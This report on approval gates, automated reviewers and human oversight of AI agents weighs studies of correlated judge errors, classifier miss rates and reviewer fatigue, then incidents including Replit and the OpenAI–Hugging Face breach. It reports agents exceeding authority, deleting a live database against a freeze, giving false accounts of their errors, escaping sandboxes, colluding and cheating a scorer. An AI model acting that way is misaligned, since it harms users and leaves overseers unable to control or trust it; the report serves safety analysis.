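Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Errors were also correlated in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

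Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading other models by comparing their answers with its own. This counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge gave the same one, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. The overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company. In a payment system, a reviewing model could similarly approve a wrong supplier because it would have chosen the same one.

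A gate usually either allows or blocks an action. Its owner most needs to know how often two checkers are both wrong about the same action. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often models made the same mistake when choosing the better of two responses. They compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with three leading commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), using 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

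| Judges | Test | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three leading commercial | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| Three leading commercial | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |

An error correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. On RewardBench, the three commercial judges came from different companies and were each 91 to 93% accurate, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was less accurate than the average single judge.

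The correlation shows how little a second judge would add. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and the correlation is 0.56, the chance that both are wrong is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

The second judge therefore repeats about six in ten of the first judge's mistakes, whereas an independent judge would repeat fewer than one in ten. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6, well above the 0.1 in the earlier payments example. Nobody has shown that this value also applies to payments, but an owner would need a joint test to justify using a lower one.

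Adding more judges of the same kind has a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is their average error correlation. The main panel had ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

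Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation between their errors, which was only 0.07 for a leading commercial model and an open-weight one. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time on RewardBench, so giving one of them a veto over payments would probably block many legitimate payments.

Some of the apparent overlap in the judges' errors may come from wrong reference answers, since accurate judges will all seem to make the same error when the reference answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers hardly changed the correlation for their main panel. This result is less reassuring for judges who are right 92% of the time, because wrong reference answers could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

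Even different kinds of automated judges may share weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models specialized for scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors. The paper's possible explanations include similar training, unstated scoring conventions and an overly literal reading of the criteria, but its data could not separate them.

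### A simulated gate that weighs risk and reversibility

If every extra check costs something and none is perfect, an owner has to choose which actions to check most closely. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated a gate that makes this choice for each action. The gate estimates the chance that the action is wrong and how bad the result would be, and multiplies the two to get the action's risk. It then chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

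remaining risk + cost of computing + cost of interrupting someone

In the main simulation, the gate could let an action run or choose from three kinds of check. The simulation assumed how well each check worked:

| Option | Share of failures that remain | When the gate can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the action directly | 100% | Always |
| Verify it automatically | 42% | Always |
| Try it in a sandbox | 15% | Reversible changes |
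| Ask a person for approval | 4% | Irreversible actions with an estimated consequence of at least 0.55 out of 1 |

Suppose three actions each have a 20% chance of being wrong. With the paper's basic cost settings, the gate would compare these totals:

| Action | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the invoices | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | n/a | n/a |
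| Edit a draft record | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | n/a |
| Send a large payment | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | n/a | **0.06** |

CASEL runs the search, tries the edit in a sandbox and refers the payment to a person. A gate based only on the chance of error would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read information, 28% made reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. Some tasks were harder than others, so errors tended to cluster within tasks. A task succeeded if none of its actions failed, and counted as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more.

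The comparison included gates that ranked actions by chance of error, by consequence, or by the product of the two, and gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available. These gates and CASEL all used the same amount of computation per action, a little under half of what verifying everything would use.

| Gate | Harmful tasks | Successful tasks | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
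| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Verify everything | 15.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Rank by chance of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by chance × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Among the gates that used the same amount of computing, ranking by consequence produced the fewest harmful tasks but also the fewest successful ones. It applied its strongest checks to serious actions even when they were unlikely to be wrong, which left more small errors elsewhere. CASEL did no better on harmful tasks than simply multiplying the chance of error by its consequence, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals for a similar average amount of harm.

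When Zhang and colleagues limited CASEL to automatic verification instead of letting it match the check to the action's reversibility, the share of harmful tasks rose from 7.0% to 15.5%. In a separate test, they removed information about the user's intent from 10% of actions. When the gate could ask a question before these actions, the share of harmful tasks fell from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of compute.

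Adding a cumulative risk budget made the results worse, with 11.8% of tasks harmful. Each action that ran directly used up part of the budget according to its estimated risk, and the gate checked later actions more closely once the budget ran out. The results were worse because the extra checks fell on low-risk actions near the end of a task. The risk estimates were also too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly, and the budget did not count harm from actions that failed despite a check.

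This result is not evidence against a bank's daily limit on payments. The bank adds up actual dollars, so it does not need to estimate risk, and it refuses any payment that would exceed the limit instead of choosing how carefully to check it.

The simulation can compare ways of assigning checks under its assumptions and show whether their ranking changes when those assumptions do. Halving every check's effectiveness raised the share of harmful tasks under CASEL to 21.0%, but the gate that ranked by chance of error still did worse, at 24.3%. The simulation did not include an attacker, and it cannot show that a real reviewer would stop 96% of failures or that a company would have harmful outcomes in 7% of tasks.

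Its evidence about rare losses is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues tested a statistical rule for certifying that the average loss from directly executed actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below a limit. An average below the limit could still include an occasional disaster. With 40,000 records, the lowest limit the rule could certify in every run was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. With 160,000 records, it was 0.009.

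### How much people catch

Real reviewers may fall well short of the 96% that CASEL assumes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like spending, messages and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

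One group approved or refused every action, and another used a model to review each action. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. About 40% of the overreach went ahead when people decided on every action, 46% with the reviewing model and 60% with standing rules. Actions that the task required usually went ahead in all three groups.

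Standing rules did badly mainly because people put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Fatigue from frequent requests cannot explain why the group with standing rules did worse than the group that decided on everything, because it saw an average of only 10.9 approval requests, compared with 18 for the other group. Yan compared whole designs, so the study cannot isolate the cause.

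A clerk's miss rate could be lower or higher than these figures. Some participants may have been happy with an action they had not requested, whereas a payment to the wrong account is plainly an error. A trained clerk with a purchase order can also check the payment against it. But more than a third of the actions in the study were overreach, while only one in 1,000 of the payments agent's proposals is wrong. A clerk who rarely sees an error may look less carefully.

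People also miss mistakes when they can inspect an agent's work in detail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, the research prototype that contains the ActionGuard gate. In the first, people used the agent for several tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one of these, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it although the cart held only two.

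The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with this display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. Still, the results are a reason for an owner to test whether a new approval screen helps reviewers catch errors, since they may like a screen even if it doesn't help.

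Sending more actions to a human reviewer can also make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of controls on coding agents, finds that when the reviewer gets tired, safety is highest if the gate sends only some actions for review. As an invented example, suppose a clerk who checks all 400 daily payments catches half of the wrong ones. If a program instead selects 40 payments that include 80% of the wrong ones, and the clerk catches 90% of those, the clerk catches 72% of all the wrong payments. The benefit disappears if the program's selection misses too many of them.

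Users may also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a short script may not show which files the script will change. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't be used to measure how often approval works.

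*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests giving reviewers a break, retraining or a change of task when they miss planted errors. The company could then respond to a decline in a reviewer's performance before a real wrong payment revealed it. The planted payments have to be impossible to execute, in case a reviewer approves one.

Experiments like these can estimate how often people miss common or planted errors, but they include too few decisions to show that a reviewer would catch a rare and severe error, such as a forgery unlike any the company has seen.

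### Restricting what an agent may do

A rule that removes a permission can block a harmful action even if no person notices it. Yan describes several such designs, including Progent, which creates rules about the tools an agent may use and the details of each request. For a payments agent, such a rule might allow transfers only to registered accounts. The rule protects against a harmful action only if it covers that action and the system classifies the action correctly.

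Yan tested the classification separately, with a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name and description and decides whether the tool can, for example, spend money or delete data. The program applies the user's rules before it passes on a request. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If the classification is missing or uncertain, the program asks the user.

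On 100 tools that the developers had not used to refine it, the classifier agreed with human reviewers about the main kind of action for 90% and matched their full list of action types for 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so these results may understate the classifier's accuracy on ordinary ones. A confident mistake could still exempt a dangerous tool from the rule meant for it.

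The classifier also classifies each tool by what it can do in general, not by what a particular request will do, so it cannot distinguish a test database from the live one. A tool's supplier can write a misleading description or include a prompt injection aimed at the classifier. Yan did not test either attack.

The AgentDojo benchmark gives an agent a legitimate task while an attacker tries to make it perform another, and measures both security and completed work. Yan adopted these separate measures to study human approval, but in that study the agent exceeded its instructions without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues plan to test CASEL on AgentDojo but have not yet done so. The success and harm figures from both studies therefore do not show how either design would perform against prompt injection.

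Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. Narrow credentials should hold up better against them, because text in an invoice can't add permissions to a credential, but this is an inference from how credentials work, not the result of an attack test.

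## Records of deployed gates and reports of incidents

Several companies that sell coding agents publish figures on how their approval gates perform in daily use. These records cover many more actions than most experiments do, but each company chose what to publish, and most of the figures concern routine requests. Rare and serious failures appear mainly in incident reports.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

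Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The later post takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone does not measure how well a user stops dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless and a careful user should approve them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each refuse 30 of the 1,000, giving both an approval rate of 97%. One refuses the dangerous request and 29 safe but unwanted ones, while the other refuses 30 at random and so has only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

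Requests that a reviewer should refuse provide better evidence of careless review. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so that figure does not show how well people spot danger.

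Many users also switch off part of the gate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% covers only the requests that still reached a person, so it excludes the actions these settings let through.

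Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). They also let the agent proceed without approval more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That can work for a draft program, which they can still correct, but a payment may already have left the account by the time they step in. Experienced users may also take on different tasks, so the figures do not show that experience alone causes the difference.

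Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide whether to let an agent take an action, in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. The practitioners said it depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A gate that learned from such approvals could give standing permission for actions that someone approved only because they were tired. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, since an agent that is refused only one action may try to reach the same result another way.

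### Automated reviewers in coding agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, a language model replaces the person who approves actions. The agent may read files and edit them inside the current project without this review. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage examines the flagged actions and can let them proceed.

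Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which an agent pursued the user's goal but exceeded what the user had authorized. Overeager actions in the company's incident log include deleting remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and trying to restructure a live database.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
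|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the tool far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The two stages are not redundant controls, because the second can overrule the first and never checks what the first allowed. They also use the same model and almost identical instructions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

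In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without agreeing to the permanent deletion the agent chose. A payment gate could make the same mistake by treating a general instruction to settle the month's bills as approval to pay a particular new account.

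One part of the design reduces a shared cause of failure. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so text hidden in an invoice cannot reach it directly. Without that context, however, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

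An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was deliberately vague, and examined 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the actions were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The paper does not claim that this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work, but the 17% figure is not a reliable guide for an owner whose staff give vague instructions.

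The unreviewed edits are also an example of mislabeling. Auto mode treats an edit inside the project as low-risk because the user can normally reverse it, but an edit to a file that controls live equipment can have the same effect as a dangerous command.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and asks a separate reviewing agent for approval only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

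The design combines the two routes by using a sandbox to limit what most actions can affect and a reviewer to gate the rest. The reviewer does not check for harm inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee. Their testers misled it into approving commands the user had not authorized.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar gate. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that its classifier can open files before deciding, because a command to run a script does not show what the script does. They also reran the same cases and tightened the instructions where verdicts were inconsistent, such as six approvals and four refusals. Besanson's guarantee for combined gates requires each gate to give the same verdict every time on the same case, so this test would be useful for any model-based gate.

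| Gate and test | Actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's tests | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real overeager actions, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code, *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 31.9% of harmless actions reviewed | 81% in vaguely worded tasks |
| Codex, OpenAI's tests | 0.9% of real requests reviewed | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
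| Cursor, company figures | About 4% of actions reviewed | Not published |

OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of real requests, a higher share than Claude Code users approve, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate. The miss rates are more informative, and they are high by industrial standards. Even when demands are rare, a SIL 1 control may fail on at most one demand in ten, so a gate with a 9.7% miss rate barely qualifies and one with a 17% miss rate does not.

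Anthropic's study with paid testers is also a rare test of a person and a model together. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands and allowed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the planted commands. A person reviewing only what the classifier allowed would therefore have caught a smaller share than the testers' average rate suggests, as the theory of hard cases predicts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

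### Attacks, flagged sessions and prevented actions

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. When the newest Claude models ran with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models rather than the gate. A gate's effect was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

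These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Repeating one scenario ten times also gives less information than running ten different scenarios would. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, zero successes shows only that the attack success rate is below about 4%, at 95% confidence.

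Evidence from real use is consistent with Anthropic's experiments but harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A language model graded the harm. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so the 6.3% is not the rate of serious harm across all sessions with manual approval.

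Companies seldom describe the harm a gate prevented, but Anthropic gives three cases from its own offices in which a classifier blocked an agent's action. In the first, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units, which would have destroyed training work in progress. In the third, a user asked for permission to read billing records, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. However, the classifier's miss rate cannot be calculated from these cases without knowing how many similar actions it allowed.

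After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user. This limits how many times a misled agent can try to get an action past the block.

### The controls that developers describe

Published figures cover only a few well-known products. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range through interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, whose agents worked in customer support, information technology, banking and other areas.

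Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram of it. This safety engineering tool places the risk in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Preventive controls block the causes, and protective controls reduce the consequences. The cause side roughly corresponds to redundant controls and the consequence side to bounded-consequence analysis.

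| Control | Developers who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, responses or output formats | 15 | A predefined workflow replaces free planning |
| Checks on actions and results, often by a model | 14 | A second agent checks the first one's explanation |
| Filters on data going in or out | 11 | The product masks personal details |
| Access control | 9 | The agent never combines a confidential sales database with a web search |
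| Limits on tools and their effects | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose |
| Human confirmation | 7 | The agent asks before running a delete function |
| Timeouts | 3 | The agent stops after too many attempts |

The ban on combining the database with a web search is a rule about sequences. Of these controls, the timeouts are the closest to a cumulative budget, but they stop a single task that runs too long and do not add up harm across tasks.

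Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many of the controls relied on language models, and one developer objected that such a check adds "another point of failure". A model that can only refuse actions cannot create a new wrong payment, though it can block a genuine one. But adding a model can make the product less safe if it can overrule another check, or if people become less careful because it is there.

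Some problems came from the way companies divide work. Fifteen developers described limited responsibility for risks in components that other teams had built. One found a vulnerability in another team's tool, but that team did not prioritize the repair, so the developer's team had to work around it. If an owner counts that tool as a safeguard, there may be nobody responsible for keeping it working. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort that controls require, and 12 mentioned losses in the agent's performance.

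The counts cover only what developers brought up in an hour's conversation. Seven described human confirmation, but the other 28 products may also have used it. All 35 developers worked for one company and had already dealt with risks from agents, so they may have been more aware of those risks than most developers. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the controls worked.

### What public incident reports leave out

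Incident reports can show that a kind of failure is possible and which controls were in place when it happened, but they rarely show how common it is. Of the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 97 involved Claude Code and 61 involved Codex. These counts do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because nobody has published how many actions each agent took. The collection also mixes 158 cases of confirmed harm with 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 flaws with no demonstrated effect.

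Reporting also distorts how severe incidents appear. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, among cases where the study could establish whether the user could recover from the damage. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share is probably lower among agents' mistakes in general. But users cannot report a leaked password they never learn about. In 8% of the cases where the study could tell, the victim remained unaware and a security researcher reported the incident.

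The same reports give reason not to rely on the agent to reveal its mistakes. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. An owner who calculates a loss from the time to detection should therefore measure how long detection takes without the agent's help.

### Ariane 5: two units with one fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software.

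The inquiry board traced the loss to software from the earlier Ariane 4. The program converted a measurement related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster and the value exceeded it. The backup shut down first, and the active unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then treated the active unit's error data as real flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

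The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to a sound one. But here both units received the same input and ran the same program. The conversion was unnecessary, because it belonged to a function that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. A test with a realistic Ariane 5 flight path would have revealed the problem, but the project had not run one on the units.

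Separate controls protected people, and they worked because they did not depend on the inertial units being right. The rocket had no crew, the launch site kept people away from the danger area, and a self-destruct system destroyed the vehicle once it began to break up. The debris fell near the launch site and hurt nobody, although the rocket and its four scientific satellites were lost.

### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

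Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that had been unused for years, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on.

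When the market opened, the old function began sending orders. It should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades to another part of the system, so it kept sending them. The server sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and made about four million trades. The harm came from the number of trades, each of which could look ordinary on its own.

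Several controls existed on paper or could have helped:

- Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.
- The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

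By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. These totaled more than 3,000 times the limit. A person watching a screen is a poor substitute for an automatic cap when a system can make more than 1,000 trades a second.

Knight's staff made the losses worse when they first tried to fix the problem. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers then started running the old function too. Stopping the system finally limited the loss. Knight survived only because investors rescued it, and another company took it over the next year. Knight's software was not AI, but an AI agent with a payment tool can repeat an error in the same way.

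### Replit: an instruction instead of a gate

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. He told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives.

The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no gate outside the model enforced it. The agent also had credentials for the live data, so the instruction was the only safeguard against a mistaken command causing the loss.

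The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. The loss was temporary because a backup survived the deletion, not because the agent recognized its error or gave good advice. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the service would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The company also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Both measures reduce what the agent can do. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the company's response, which are good evidence that the failure happened but not of how often Replit's agent ignored instructions.

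### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious of these cases involving AI agents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of several models' cybersecurity skills. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an unreleased research model as the main source of the behaviour.

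METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, jointly investigated an incident involving about 1,200 agents taking a test called ExploitGym. The agents were meant to work in separate sandboxes, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

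The sandboxes should have limited each agent's effects. OpenAI reports that the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, which supports treating that infrastructure as a common cause of failure. The agents also cooperated, so adding up what each could do alone is unreliable, because a group can combine what its members discover.

Monitoring did not stop the attack in time either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs beforehand. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop. A warning limits harm only if someone has the duty and the power to stop the work when it appears. The unread emails at Knight Capital had the same weakness.

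OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a useful control but did not apply it where its models ran with reduced safeguards. Process plants face a similar problem during start-up and maintenance. The claim comes from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, and the guardrails might have detected the attack without stopping it.

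Part of the response came from outside OpenAI, the company whose controls had failed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and found that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face was able to cut off access without knowing who the attacker was or waiting for OpenAI's investigation. An owner can arrange something similar by letting the bank or another outside party freeze an agent's credentials.

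OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter limits on network access, several layers of confinement, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. It also includes changes to how the company trains its models, which fits its conclusion, reported by CyberScoop, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models behaved in ways their developers did not intend) as of security.

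Accounts of the agents' purpose changed as evidence came out. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to the test, while the investigators' summary in August emphasized their efforts to fool the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a better test result, with no evident wish to do damage. A gate that looked only for hostile intent could miss such behaviour, whereas checking whether the action was authorized would not require knowing the motive.

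Other incidents may look related without sharing a cause. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said separate incidents had involved the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI security. To count them all as one common-cause failure, an analyst would need evidence of a shared defect, such as the same software or misconfiguration.

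The outside investigation was also narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on a total of six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, not the two months in which the behaviour developed. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data could show how often such incidents had occurred before one reached another company.
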